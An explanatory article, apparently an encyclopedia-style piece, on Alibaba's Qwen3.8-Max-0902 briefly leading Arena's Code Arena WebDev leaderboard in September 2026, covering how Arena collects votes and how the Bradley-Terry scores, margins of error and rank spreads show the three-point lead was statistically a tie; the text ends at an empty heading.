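# Qwen3.8-Max-0902's first place on the Code Arena WebDev leaderboard in September 2026

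## What was ranked, and what happened on 2 September 2026

Qwen3.8-Max-0902 is a large language model from the Chinese technology company Alibaba. On 2 September 2026 it entered the Code Arena WebDev leaderboard in first place with 1,691 points. This public leaderboard compares AI models at building websites and web apps. The model scored 3 points more than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 (Max), 17 more than Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 (Max), and 22 more than the version of Qwen3.8-Max that Alibaba had launched a month before. Another Anthropic model overtook it within a day.

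The leaderboard is run by Arena, a company formerly named LMArena. A visitor to its site requests something, such as a landing page or a browser game, and two unnamed models each build it. The visitor then votes for the better result. Arena calculates a score for every model from all of these comparisons, called battles. Only the differences between scores are meaningful. The leaderboard covers front-end work, the part of a website that runs in the user's browser, and includes what Arena (2026) calls "agentic coding workflows", in which a model works through several steps and uses tools. On 19 June, the leaderboard was based on 391,241 votes and listed 90 models.

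Some reports call the same board "Code Arena: Frontend" or "Frontend Code Arena". The 2 September result does not concern Arena's separate boards for full-stack apps, which include the server side, or for turning an image into a web page.

Arena announced the new leader in a post on X, which Wedelek (2026) embedded in *Qwen 3.8 Max dorównuje Opusowi 5 i to za ułamek jego ceny*, a news item for the Polish site TwojePC. The post gives the correct score and leads, but the news item misstates the score as 1,629 and the input price of Claude Opus 5 as $20 per million tokens. The input price is $5; $20 is Arena's blended price, a weighted average of input and output prices. The item also reports that Qwen3.8-Max-0902 ranked first in two of the board's categories, Data & Analytics and Consumer Product, and second in Brand & Marketing, Gaming and Simulations.

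### The exact model

Qwen is both Alibaba's family of models and the team that develops it. "Max" marks the top tier of the family, 3.8 is the generation, and 0902 is a date, 2 September. The date marks the model as a snapshot, meaning a fixed version. Customers use it through an API, which lets their own software send requests to the model on Alibaba's servers. *Alibaba releases Qwen3.8-Max-0902 for coding, agents and vision* (van Weelie, 2026) gives its API identifier as qwen3.8-max-0902, with qwen3.8-max-2026-09-02 as an alias. Both names refer to the version that Arena ranked, while the plain name qwen3.8-max can point to different versions over time.

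The model has 2.4 trillion parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts, but it uses only about 95 billion of them, roughly 4 percent, for each token. A token is the unit of text, often part of a word, by which companies measure and bill the use of a model. This design is called mixture of experts. In the model card for the August version, Qwen lists 92 layers and 512 "experts", which are small parallel networks within a layer. For each token, the model uses ten experts selected to suit it and one shared expert that handles every token. This reduces the computation needed, but all 2.4 trillion parameters must still be held in memory, so few organisations could run the model on their own machines.

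The model's context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once, is 1 million tokens. A single answer can be up to 128,000 tokens long, and the model can use up to 256,000 more for reasoning before it answers.

The "(Max)" after Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 is an effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons before it replies. The "Max" in Qwen3.8-Max-0902 is unrelated, and Arena's entry for that model shows no effort setting. The August version defaulted to its highest setting, "xhigh", so the September snapshot may well have competed at that setting too.

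### What Alibaba changed

Alibaba made the September version by giving the August model further training, known as post-training, aimed at coding and at what the company calls "Cowork", meaning office tasks such as preparing documents and analyses. King of Computer Media's *Major upgrade through post-training alone!* (2026) describes the underlying base as exactly the same, and TechNode's *Alibaba upgrades Qwen3.8-Max with a new 0902 snapshot* (2026) also describes an upgraded snapshot, with the context window unchanged. If that is right, any real improvement behind the 22 points came from about a month of extra work on an existing model.

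According to van Weelie, Alibaba promises in its release note better coding on engineering-scale projects and in long autonomous runs, smoother use of several tools at once, and better reading of charts, documents and images. The note has no new benchmark table, speed comparison or separate price list. Reports on the update list the areas that received extra training, but not the data or methods used.

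The Arena score is more prominent than it would otherwise be because it was the only measure of quality in the launch coverage of the September snapshot. Alibaba had published a long table of test results with the August model, covering tasks from software repair to legal and financial questions. The snapshot's 1,691 points cover only front-end work, and the office half of the update came with no figure.

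The snapshot went into use on the day of the announcement. 东方财富网's *阿里更新旗舰模型Qwen3.8-Max 前端编程能力跃居全球第一* (2026), a report from the Shanghai Securities News, lists Alibaba's API platform, its office assistant, its coding tool Qoder and the Qwen app as the first services to offer it, so people could have used the new version that afternoon without selecting it by name.

### Which weights are public

Several reports mixed up two releases and described the result as a win for open-source AI. King of Computer Media, for instance, called it "another instance of open-source models proving their strength" and told readers they could run the model on their own systems.

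Alibaba did publish the August model's weights (its parameters) for others to download and run. Qwen's release log dates this to 12 August, under the name Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* (2026), an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that this was a change of policy, because Alibaba had kept every earlier Max model to itself since the line began in January 2025 and had offered weights only for smaller models.

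Even the August weights differ from the August model that Alibaba hosts:

| | Hosted Qwen3.8-Max | Downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Text, images and video | Text only |
| Context window | 1 million tokens | 262,144 tokens, extensible to about 1 million |
| Reasoning before the answer | Optional | Always on |
| Alibaba's built-in tools | Yes | No |

The Batch's article goes further than the second row, stating that the downloadable version does not support the million-token window. But Qwen's model card allows for an extension to 1,010,000 tokens, so the shorter window is the native size, not a hard limit. The missing image input matters more for web design, since a text-only model cannot process a screenshot of the page it has just built.

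The licence resembles the permissive MIT licence, but products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must credit the model. Companies that sell access to the model, or sell coding assistants built on it, need a separate agreement once their annual revenue passes $50 million. "Open weights" is a better description than "open source", especially because Alibaba has not disclosed the training data.

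No weights appear to have been released for the September snapshot. LLM Reference's catalogue entry, *Qwen3.8-Max-0902*, lists the model as proprietary and its weights as "Not released". Van Weelie, who had covered Alibaba's open releases in August, wrote on the day that this was a hosted snapshot and "not another weights release". Neither source can rule out a later, unannounced release. People could rent the first-place model from Alibaba but could not download it. The closest model they could download was its August relative, which scored 22 points lower. Arena lists that score under a separate entry, qwen3.8-max, which is also the name of the hosted version.

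### Training on rendered pages

A model that builds a web page writes code, but voters see the page as a browser renders it. Code that runs without errors may still put a button on top of a headline or set grey text on a grey background. A model that can look at the rendered page has a chance to catch such problems.

Alibaba says it trained the August model to do so. The Batch reports that the model learned from text and images together from the start of its training, whereas some other systems attach an image reader to a finished language model. According to Alibaba, this lets the model inspect rendered output while it plans, carries out and checks its work. The company then used reinforcement learning, in which a reward system graded the model's attempts at tasks and training strengthened the behaviour that earned good grades. The reward system ran the code, judged both text and rendered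 images against written criteria, and used AI agents to inspect the results, so a page that worked but looked wrong could lose marks. The practice tasks ranged from single jobs to several days' worth of work, and from one file to nested folders.

Alibaba's launch announcement, *Alibaba Unveils Qwen3.8-Max* (Alibaba, 2026), gives examples of the results of this. It says the model can rebuild a complete front-end project from one screenshot. On RecreationBench, Alibaba's own test, the model had to reconstruct working applications by using them and observing how they behaved, with no access to the internet or their source code.

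QwenReactBench, another of Alibaba's in-house tests, is even more like Code Arena WebDev. Models build projects with React, a popular library for web interfaces. Software renders the results, an AI judge that can see images assesses them, and the outcomes are converted into a rating of the same general type as Arena's, but on a different scale. Qwen reports 1,724 points for Qwen3.8-Max, 1,538 for its predecessor Qwen3.7-Max, 1,694 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 1,770 for Claude Fable 5. Alibaba was therefore tracking how its models' pages looked, using a method much like the leaderboard's but with an AI judge instead of voters.

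This visual training plausibly helped on a board where people judge finished pages, but how much is unknown, because none of these accounts compares the model with a version that lacked it. The accounts also describe the August model. The snapshot inherits that training if it has the same base, but the reports on it don't make clear whether the extra month of post-training used rendered pages again.

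### From fourth place to first, and out of it

Alibaba rose to the top of the leaderboard in one summer. On 19 June, Claude Fable 5 led with 1,654 points, and Qwen3.7-Max was 124 points behind at 1,530. The competition then got stronger. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, in July. The company called it the largest open model in the world, according to Xinhua's *Alibaba unveils latest AI model with enhanced coding, reasoning capabilities* (2026). Claude Opus 5 joined the leaderboard on 27 July.

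Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max followed on 2 August and came fourth with 1,667 points. In the week of 3 to 9 August, Claude Opus 5 (Max) led with 1,686, 19 points ahead of Qwen3.8-Max, and Kimi K3 (Max) was second with 1,675, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of Arena's tables by the Chinese site IT之家 (IT Home).

| Model | Early August | 2 September |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | – | 1,765 |
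| Qwen3.8-Max-0902 | – | 1,691 |
| Claude Opus 5 (Max) | 1,686 | 1,688 |
| Kimi K3 (Max) | 1,675 | 1,674 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 1,667 | 1,669 |

The September scores for the three older models are calculated from the leads given in Arena's post. They differ by a point or two from the August scores, even though the model names stayed the same, because Arena recalculates scores as votes come in and new models are added. These differences are nearly as large as the lead that put Qwen3.8-Max-0902 in first place.

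Arena posted its Qwen announcement on X at 02:24 UTC on 2 September, according to the time encoded in the post's identifier. It was 10:24 in the morning in Beijing but still the evening of 1 September in California, which is presumably why Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) lists the snapshot under that date. The news agency Cailian Press (财联社) published its report, *阿里更新旗舰模型Qwen3.8-Max* (2026), 33 minutes after Arena's post.

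Anthropic had already released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September. *Agents on Rails* (Kryukov and Petrov, 2026), a post on the website of the Ruby on Rails programming framework, noted the release the next day. Arena added Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) to Code Arena WebDev on 2 September, and the model displaced the snapshot from first place with 1,765 points, a lead of 74.

The identifiers of Arena's two announcements suggest that they were posted about 15 hours apart, which would put the second at around 17:30 UTC, mid-morning in California. This fits the changelog, which confirms the order and the consecutive dates but gives no times. The leaderboard itself may have changed a little before either announcement. It is safe to say that the gap was less than a day, and 15 hours is a good estimate.

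Much of the coverage never reflected the change. King of Computer Media's article, dated 3 September, still presents the snapshot as the leader and does not mention Fable 5.1. Its claim that the snapshot beat Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 was true on the board's scores, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean that no Anthropic model ranked higher.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Max) joined the leaderboard on 5 September, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 (Max) on 23 September, Google's Gemini 4 Argon (High) a week later and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro (Max) on 23 October. The changelog records when models joined but not where they ranked. The latest first place that can be confirmed is Fable 5.1's, which may not have lasted through the autumn given these new competitors.

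In November Alibaba released a successor, Qwen4-Max, which entered Code Arena WebDev in sixth place with a preliminary score that more votes could change. Alibaba had said that the model outperformed Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3.1 Pro in coding tests, as EconoTimes' *Alibaba Says Qwen4-Max Outscored Claude and Kimi in Coding Tests* (2026) reported on 16 November. Both results can be right, because coding benchmarks and votes on finished web pages measure different things. In the week of 16 to 22 November, Qwen4-Max entered Agent Arena, a separate Arena leaderboard that tracks how models behave in longer tasks, in 18th place, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026).

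Alibaba did not release the weights of Qwen4-Max and promised smaller models from the same generation. Of its three flagship releases between August and November, only the first had downloadable weights.

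## How Code Arena turns website requests into votes

Qwen3.8-Max-0902's score came from the votes of people who asked for a web page, received two, and picked one. For example, a hair salon owner might type, "Make a booking page for my salon where customers choose a service, a day and a time."

### From the request to the vote

The owner switches on coding mode in Arena's chat window and sends the request. Arena picks two models, gives both the request, and identifies them to the owner only as Option A and Option B.

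Arena chooses the models for each battle mostly at random. Its policy on testing models, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, requires at least one publicly available model in every battle. Public models usually have equal chances of selection, but new and leading ones can appear more often, which lets a new model collect votes quickly. Arena corrects for these unequal chances in its scores, and it lists a model only after at least 1,000 votes. Qwen3.8-Max-0902 joined the leaderboard on the day it launched, so people had presumably been voting on it beforehand without knowing what it was.

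Both models now build the page in steps, using tool calls, which are structured commands that Arena's software executes. Arena's announcement of Code Arena lists tools for creating, reading and editing files and for running commands. For the salon, a model might create one file for the page's structure, one for its colours and spacing, and one for the calendar. It might then reread the calendar file, find that it gives February 30 days, and correct it. Arena logs every step, and the owner can watch the page being built in a live preview or look at the code.

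The result may be plain HTML, the basic language of web pages, or an app built with React. Since February 2026 Arena has also ranked models separately on single-document HTML pages and on React apps spread over several files.

In July 2026 Arena expanded the tools. It said at the time that models could now run any terminal command, search the web, and build apps with databases, logins and connections to outside services. A user gets these server-side features by asking for them, for instance by mentioning a database or user accounts. The salon owner mentioned neither, so the request remains a front-end job. If the owner had asked for customer accounts, the vote would presumably have counted towards the separate full-stack board.

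Test conditions can differ somewhat between models. Arena's policy allows a provider to choose the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request. The leaderboard changelog also labels some OpenAI entries "codex-harness", which presumably means they ran inside Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The entry for Qwen3.8-Max-0902 has no such label.

When both pages are ready, the owner tries them. According to Arena's help page for Code Arena, the voting buttons appear only after the owner has opened both previews. A careful owner would book a haircut on each page, try a date in the past and shrink the window to phone width before voting, but it is possible to vote after only a glance at each page.

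The owner can also ask for changes before voting. If neither calendar shows that the salon closes on Mondays, the owner can send a follow-up message to the same two models, and both revise their work. According to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, the general rule is that the pair stays the same until the user votes, and then Arena draws new models for the next request. A vote can therefore reflect how well a model revised its work as well as how good its first attempt was.

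Arena reveals the models' names once the owner has voted. Only votes cast while the models are anonymous count towards the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*. Users can also pick two models by name in another mode, but those votes don't count.

### Ties, broken pages and excluded votes

The two salon pages may be equally good, or neither may work. The clearest figures on how often this happens come from WebDev Arena, the system that Code Arena replaced. Its users had four options, and Vichare, Angelopoulos and colleagues, in *WebDev Arena*, reported how they voted:

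| Vote | WebDev Arena | Arena's text-chat board |
|---|---|---|
| Model A better | 36.6% | 34% |
| Model B better | 37% | 34% |
| Tie | 7.8% | 16% |
| Both bad | 18% | 16% |

Voters picked a winner more often when comparing web apps than when comparing text, and they were half as likely to call two acceptable results a tie. Voters also saw pages that failed to work and could vote against them, and a "both bad" vote often meant the code was broken. Some models tried to use software libraries that did not exist, and others wrote code that would not compile.

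Vichare and colleagues counted a tie as half a win for each model when calculating win rates. Arena's announcement of Code Arena does not explain how the new leaderboard treats ties or pages that fail to load. If "both bad" counts as a draw there too, a vote on two useless booking pages would favor neither model. The score would then measure which model people prefer, but not how often either one produces a usable page.

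Arena also discards some votes, using filters to detect battles in which a model revealed its identity and users whose voting patterns suggest that they choose arbitrarily.

Since March 2026 Arena has turned a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into battles, and votes from these battles have counted towards leaderboards since 12 May. Arena found that these voters favoured the model on the left and models from the same company as the one that had answered earlier in the chat. It corrects for both biases on its text, vision, search and document boards. Code Arena is not on that list, so the WebDev board may contain no such votes, or some that are uncorrected.

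### What changed in November 2025

WebDev Arena opened in December 2024 with a much narrower task. Every model had to write a React app in a single file, using the programming language TypeScript and the styling toolkit Tailwind. Willison remarked in his blog post *WebDev Arena* that the "web development" test was actually a test of those three technologies. The models also had to deliver their code in a fixed data format, with a title, a description and a list of the software it needed.

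Vichare and colleagues ran several models with and without that format, and every model scored higher without it, by 13 to 89 points. The smaller gains were close to the margin of error, but even 13 points is more than four times the gap between Qwen3.8-Max-0902 and Claude Opus 5 (Max). The software around a model can therefore change its score by as much as the gap between two closely ranked models.

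Many WebDev Arena users clicked on samples on the start page instead of writing their own requests. The five most common requests, led by one for a copy of the code editor VS Code, came up about 16,000 times. When Vichare and colleagues removed duplicates, the number of votes fell from 103,096 to 61,473. The order of the models barely changed, which suggests that the repetition had done little harm to the ranking. Half of the requests had 11 tokens or fewer, roughly the length of "Build a booking page for a hair salon".

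On 12 November 2025, Arena moved the WebDev leaderboard to Code Arena, where models could plan, use tools and revise their work over several turns. Users could return to a saved session or share a link to a page. The first version produced HTML, CSS and JavaScript, and Arena promised to add multi-file React apps later.

Arena started the new board from zero, arguing that votes gathered with different tools and rules would contaminate the new scores. It kept the old table online only as a record, and scores from before the change can't be compared with Qwen3.8-Max-0902's 1,691 points. Arena ruled out a merger in its announcement, although InfoQ's *Code Arena Launches as a New Benchmark for Real-World AI Coding Performance* implied a later one by reporting that the old data "hasn't yet been merged".

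### The task categories, and where the model ranked

A salon's booking page and a chess game require different things of a model, so Arena analysed more than 250,000 requests collected over five months and grouped them into seven categories by what users wanted. Arena's *Product Changelog* dates the categories to 8 May 2026. Each has its own ranking, calculated in the same way as the main one but only from battles of that type. Wedelek reported the September snapshot's rank in five of the categories.

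| Category | Example of a request | Rank of Qwen3.8-Max-0902 |
|---|---|---|
| Data & Analytics Applications | A cryptocurrency tracker with charts | 1 |
| Consumer Product & Platform Applications | A shop, chat app or booking service | 1 |
| Brand, Marketing & Informational Websites | A landing page or portfolio | 2 |
| Gaming | Chess with a computer opponent | 2 |
| Simulations | A graph of a function and its derivatives | 2 |
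| Reference-Based Design | A copy of the Windows 95 desktop | Not reported |
| Content Creation & Editing Tools | A logo maker or drawing tool | Not reported |

Reference-Based Design is the most common category, with about 29 percent of requests compared with 15.3 percent for Simulations, but it is one of the two without a reported rank. Launch publicity tends to feature the best results, so the snapshot may have ranked third or lower in both of those categories, though no published figure confirms this. The reported ranks date from the snapshot's debut, and Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) probably took first place in several categories when it overtook the snapshot the next day.

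The salon page belongs in the consumer category, where the snapshot came first. A request can have several labels, so if the owner had asked for a page that looked like Airbnb, it would also have belonged in Reference-Based Design. The consumer category includes social networks and streaming sites as well, and one of Arena's examples is a browser extension that gives Google Drive a cyberpunk look. First place there is therefore only weak evidence of how well the snapshot builds booking pages. Each category also has fewer votes than the whole leaderboard, so its ranking is less certain.

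A model's performance can vary widely with the type of request. In WebDev Arena, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash was among the weakest models at games but did much better in other categories. DeepSeek-R1 was good at job boards but noticeably worse at portfolio sites, although both count as website design.

Arena also found that business sites, dashboards and consumer apps were a growing share of requests, while the share of games and simulations was shrinking. This shift favours a model whose reported first places are in dashboards and consumer apps, even if the model doesn't change.

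### What a vote can detect

Arena argues for this method by pointing to the weakness of fixed coding benchmarks, which typically check whether code compiles and passes a prepared set of tests. Such tests can confirm that a function returns the right date, but they wouldn't show whether customers find the calendar confusing. Arena also argues that building software involves planning, trying and refining, and that an evaluation should include those steps. Live users also make requests that no test author thought of, and their requests change as people find new uses for the models.

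Arena asks voters to consider whether the app works, whether it is clear and responsive, and whether it matches the request. Design and taste count too. A person who has used both salon pages for two minutes can judge all of these reasonably well. The owner will notice a button that does nothing, a price list that is hard to read, or a missing choice of service.

Turning requests into votes depends on running the code. Zhuo, Jin and colleagues built a similar platform on the software behind Arena's text-chat board and described it in *BIGCODEARENA* (2025). Users saw two anonymous answers and the running programs, which they could click through and edit. Over five months the platform collected more than 14,000 conversations with ten models, in ten programming languages. The researchers ranked the models using 4,731 votes from conversations that had at least two turns and in which the code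 had been run.

Zhuo and colleagues asked AI judges to predict the human votes. Most judges became substantially more reliable when they received the results of running the code, such as screenshots, along with the code. The researchers also cite earlier studies in which people often misjudged whether code was correct when they had not run it. In one of their examples, two programs for a photo gallery looked equally plausible as text, but only one produced an attractive, working page.

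*ArtifactsBench* (2025), by Zhang and colleagues at the Chinese company Tencent, replaced the voters with automated grading. It consists of 1,825 tasks, such as web pages, charts and small games. Software runs each result and takes screenshots at several moments, and an AI model that can read images grades them against a checklist written for the task. Its ranking of models was 94.4 percent consistent with WebDev Arena's, so much of what the voters rewarded must have been visible in screenshots or covered by an ordinary checklist. That figure covers a whole list of models, many far apart in ability, so it doesn't mean that such a system could separate two models 3 points apart.

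Speed could also influence votes. BigCodeArena shows neither result until both models have finished, because users might otherwise favour the faster one. Code Arena shows each page while the model is still building it, so the salon owner can see which model finishes first. Arena stores the delay with each vote and says it checks whether changes to its interface affect voting.

The setting in which people compare models also matters. *Copilot Arena Helps Rank Real-World LLM Coding Abilities*, a 2025 Carnegie Mellon University paper by Chi and colleagues, describes a platform that collects preferences from programmers at work. Copilot Arena runs inside a code editor and offers two suggestions for the code a programmer is writing, without naming the models. The paper reports more than 4.5 million suggestions from ten models and over 11,000 choices between paired suggestions. The resulting ranking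 differed from those of existing evaluations, which Chi and colleagues attributed to more realistic data and tasks. Preferences were similar across programming languages but varied considerably with the type of task.

BigCodeArena found a similar pattern within a single platform, where Alibaba's older Qwen2.5 models were competitive in some web frameworks but struggled with PyGame, a toolkit for games, and Vue, an alternative to React. A model that wins votes for new web pages may therefore be a weaker choice for extending an existing program, where a programmer wants a few lines that fit the surrounding code.

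### What a voter rarely sees

Suppose the owner prefers Option B, which has a calmer design and a smoother calendar. Several faults could have escaped a two-minute trial.

Security is the hardest quality to judge by looking. The page might accept harmful code typed into the "name" field, or let any visitor find a secret key for another service. Neither fault is visible on the screen or does any harm in a test with one friendly user.

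Accessibility, meaning whether people with disabilities can use the page, is only partly visible. An owner who uses a mouse won't discover that the calendar can't be used with a keyboard, or that a screen reader, which reads pages aloud for blind users, announces every date as "button". Low contrast is easier to spot, though people with good eyesight may not mind it.

Maintainability becomes apparent months later, when the salon changes its prices and someone has to find them in the code. Code Arena lets voters read the files, but Arena describes its users as a mix of enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users, many of whom wouldn't know what to look for. BigCodeArena addressed this by adding optional ratings for correctness, efficiency and maintainability alongside the overall vote. A single choice between A and B combines these qualities and gives no weight to anything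 the voter didn't check.

Voters also can't judge how a page behaves under load, because one person tries it once, with no other customers on it. On a front-end task, the page may not store bookings at all. It can display "Your appointment is confirmed" even though no record exists outside the owner's browser. Preventing two customers from booking the same chair at 10 o'clock takes a server and a database, which this kind of battle does not require.

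## What a three-point lead means

If the scores of Qwen3.8-Max-0902 and Claude Opus 5 (Max) on 2 September were exactly right, voters would choose the Qwen model's page in about 504 of every 1,000 battles between the two. But each score was an estimate from a limited number of votes, and the uncertainty was several times as large as the lead.

### From votes to points

Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, which ranks competitors by the results of paired contests. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) credits Zermelo with introducing the method in 1929 and Bradley and Terry with rediscovering it in 1952. The method gives each competitor a positive number, its strength. A's chance of beating B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths, so a model with a strength of 3 should win three out of four battles against a model with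 a strength of 1.

Arena's software estimates the models' strengths by finding the values that make the recorded votes most probable. Because it fits all the models together, a win over a strong opponent counts for more than a win over a weak one, and Arena can compare models that have rarely met. If Claude Opus 5 (Max) beats Kimi K3 (Max) slightly more often than Qwen3.8-Max-0902 does, that is evidence about how Claude and Qwen compare, even if they have never met in a battle.

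The leaderboard converts strengths to points on a logarithmic scale, on which 400 extra points mean ten times the strength. The rule then needs only one input, A's lead over B in points, written here as d:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

For a lead of 3 points, d/400 is 0.0075. Ten to the power of −0.0075 is 0.983, and 1 divided by 1.983 is 0.504, or 50.4 percent. The other leads from the first days of September work out in the same way:

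| Lead | Between which models | Leader's chance of winning a battle | Expected result of 1,000 battles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | Qwen3.8-Max-0902 over Claude Opus 5 (Max) | 50.4% | 504 to 496 |
| 17 points | Qwen3.8-Max-0902 over Kimi K3 (Max) | 52.4% | 524 to 476 |
| 22 points | Qwen3.8-Max-0902 over the August Qwen3.8-Max | 53.2% | 532 to 468 |
| 74 points | Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) over Qwen3.8-Max-0902 | 60.5% | 605 to 395 |

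Even the 22 points that Alibaba gained in a month amount to about 32 more wins per 1,000 battles than an even split. A user who builds a handful of pages with each version might well not notice the difference.

Because the formula uses only differences between ratings, researchers can centre the scale on any number. *ArtifactArena* (2026), a paper that ranks things built by AI models, uses 1,000, while *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) uses 1,500.

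Leads also add up. Qwen3.8-Max-0902 was 3 points ahead of Claude Opus 5 (Max), which was 14 ahead of Kimi K3 (Max), so it led Kimi K3 by the 17 points that Arena announced. Leads add up because the scoring assumes that each model has one strength, regardless of the request or opponent. This is a simplification for models that do better at dashboards than at games, and their overall score is an average over the requests that Arena's users happened to make.

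News reports often call the points "Elo", after the rating system used in chess. Arena's method shares a formula with Elo, but a chess rating changes after each game and so depends on the order of games. Arena fits all the votes at once, so their order doesn't affect the scores.

The basic Bradley-Terry model does not account for ties. If Code Arena counts a tie as half a win for each model, the 504 "wins" above include half of the ties. With the same share of undecided votes as in WebDev Arena, 1,000 battles between the two leaders would produce about 375 wins for the Qwen model, 367 for Claude and 258 votes for neither.

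Statisticians have other ways to handle ties. Ameli and colleagues tried two established formulas on Arena's chat data and found that the predicted ties were off by more than 10 percent. They got a far better fit by letting the tendency to tie vary between pairs of models. Nobody appears to have published such an analysis for the WebDev board, but treating a quarter of the votes differently could plausibly move a score by a few points.

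### Checking the scale

Arena's own descriptions leave some doubt about the formula. In *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil wrote that they normally multiply the fitted values by 400 and add 1,000. Read literally, this describes a scale that uses base e (about 2.718) instead of base 10. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) interprets Arena's scores that way and converts a 400-point lead into a 73 percent chance of winning. With base 10, the same lead gives a 90.9 percent chance. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* uses base 10 and describes its method as standard leaderboard practice.

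The margins of error on the WebDev board show that its scores use the base-10 scale. Each vote gives limited information about a model's strength, so the number of votes limits how narrow the margin can be. IT之家's table of Arena's rankings for the week of 31 August to 6 September lists Qwen3.8-Max-0902 with 1,868 votes and a margin of plus or minus 16 points. With that many votes in evenly matched battles, the margin should be about 16 points on the base-10 scale and about 36 on the other.

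Claude Opus 5 (Max) had 10,904 votes and a margin of error of 8 points. The expected margin is 6.5 points if the scores use base 10 and 15 if they use base e. Counting ties as half-wins would make both expected margins slightly smaller, but the base-e figure would still be far above 8. Arena's current WebDev scores therefore use base 10, and the percentages in the table above are right. With base e, a 3-point lead would mean even less, a 50.2 percent chance of winning.

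### How uncertain the scores were

The margin next to a score is a 95 percent confidence interval. If Arena collected fresh votes many times, about 95 percent of the intervals calculated this way would contain the model's true score. The interval reflects only random variation in the votes. Problems with the voters, the requests or the selection of models can shift a score without widening its interval.

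LMArena, as Arena was then called, publicly released the code for the calculation as *Arena-Rank*. The software estimates the variance of each score from a formula, whereas an older version repeatedly resampled the votes. In the example on its download page, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro has a rating of 1,124.07 and a variance of 10.85. The square root of the variance is the standard error, 3.29 points. Multiplying that by 1.96 gives 6.46, so the interval runs from 1,117.61 to 1,130.53.

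A score's margin of error shrinks as the number of votes grows, but only with the square root of that number, so halving the margin takes four times as many votes.

The earliest available margin of error for Qwen3.8-Max-0902 is plus or minus 16 points, from IT之家's weekly table. The model had fewer votes at its debut a few days earlier, though Arena's rules required at least 1,000. Its margin of error then was therefore probably between 16 and about 22 points, or five to seven times the lead.

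The two scores have margins of error of 16 and 8 points. If those errors are independent, the difference between the scores has a margin of about 18 points, larger than either. The measured 3-point lead is therefore consistent with anything from a 15-point deficit to a 21-point lead. If every size of gap was equally plausible beforehand, the chance that the Qwen model was actually ahead of Claude Opus 5 (Max) on 2 September was about 63 percent, or 60 percent with the wider margin of 22 points.

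By the end of that week, Qwen3.8-Max-0902 had slipped to 1,686 points, 2 behind Claude Opus 5 (Max), which still had 1,688. The same calculation now gives the Qwen model a 41 percent chance of being the stronger model. Neither its earlier lead nor this deficit is surprising if the models are about equally good.

The snapshot's other leads were more secure. Based on the margins in the weekly table, the chance that it was truly ahead of Kimi K3 (Max) was 96 percent on the debut scores and 89 percent on the later ones. The chance that it was ahead of the August version of Qwen3.8-Max was 98 percent and then 94 percent. The month of post-training therefore probably improved the model's standing with voters, but the later gap of 16 points has a margin of 20, so there may have been no improvement.

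### Arena's rule for ties

Arena publishes two kinds of rank. The raw rank simply sorts the models by score and never allows a tie, so one model is always first, even if it leads by a fraction of a point. The rank spread shows the best and worst rank that a model could have, given the confidence intervals of all the models. Arena defines it as follows:

- Best rank = 1 + the number of models whose lower limit is above this model's upper limit.
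- Worst rank = 1 + the number of other models whose upper limit is above this model's lower limit.

Arena treats two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap. IT之家 similarly tells readers of its weekly tables to treat differences within the margin of error as ties.

The rule gives these results for the top of the board on 6 September. The rank spreads are calculated here from the rounded scores and margins in IT之家's table.

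| Raw rank | Model | Score | Votes | Interval | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-6 Astra (Max) | 1,797 ±24 | 1,199 | 1,773–1,821 | 1–2 |
| 2 | Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | 1,762 ±16 | 2,275 | 1,746–1,778 | 1–2 |
| 3 | Claude Opus 5 (Max) | 1,688 ±8 | 10,904 | 1,680–1,696 | 3–6 |
| 4 | Qwen3.8-Max-0902 | 1,686 ±16 | 1,868 | 1,670–1,702 | 3–6 |
| 5 | Kimi K3 (Max) | 1,674 ±11 | 4,546 | 1,663–1,685 | 3–7 |
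| 6 | Qwen3.8-Max | 1,670 ±12 | 3,223 | 1,658–1,682 | 3–7 |
| 7 | Claude Opus 5 (High) | 1,661 ±7 | 10,928 | 1,654–1,668 | 5–7 |

Qwen3.8-Max-0902's interval runs from 1,670 to 1,702. Only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 have lower limits above 1,702, so its best possible rank is third. Five models, including those two, have upper limits above 1,670, so its worst possible rank is sixth. Claude Opus 5 (Max) has the same range of possible ranks.

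On 2 September, before Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra joined, the snapshot's interval would have been about 1,675 to 1,707. No other model's lower limit was above 1,707, but the upper limits of Claude Opus 5 (Max), Kimi K3 (Max) and the August Qwen3.8-Max were all above 1,675. The snapshot's rank spread was therefore roughly 1 to 4, and under Arena's rule it was tied with the three models Arena announced it had overtaken.

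A first place can be much clearer than this. On 9 January 2026, an Anthropic model led LMArena's *WebDev Leaderboard* (2026) with 1,511 points, plus or minus 10. The runner-up, from OpenAI, had 1,481, plus or minus 17. The leader's lower limit of 1,501 was just above the runner-up's upper limit of 1,498, so its rank spread was 1 to 1. Lower on the board, five models with between 1,389 and 1,397 points all had a rank spread of 8 to 14.

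The rule is cautious because it compares one model's best case with every other model's worst case. Two intervals can overlap even when the difference between the scores is statistically significant, so an overlap doesn't prove that two models are equally good. For example, the snapshot's interval overlapped the August version's at its debut, but its 22-point lead slightly exceeded the 20-point margin for that difference. The 3-point lead is far too small for the choice of test to matter.

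### How many votes would settle it

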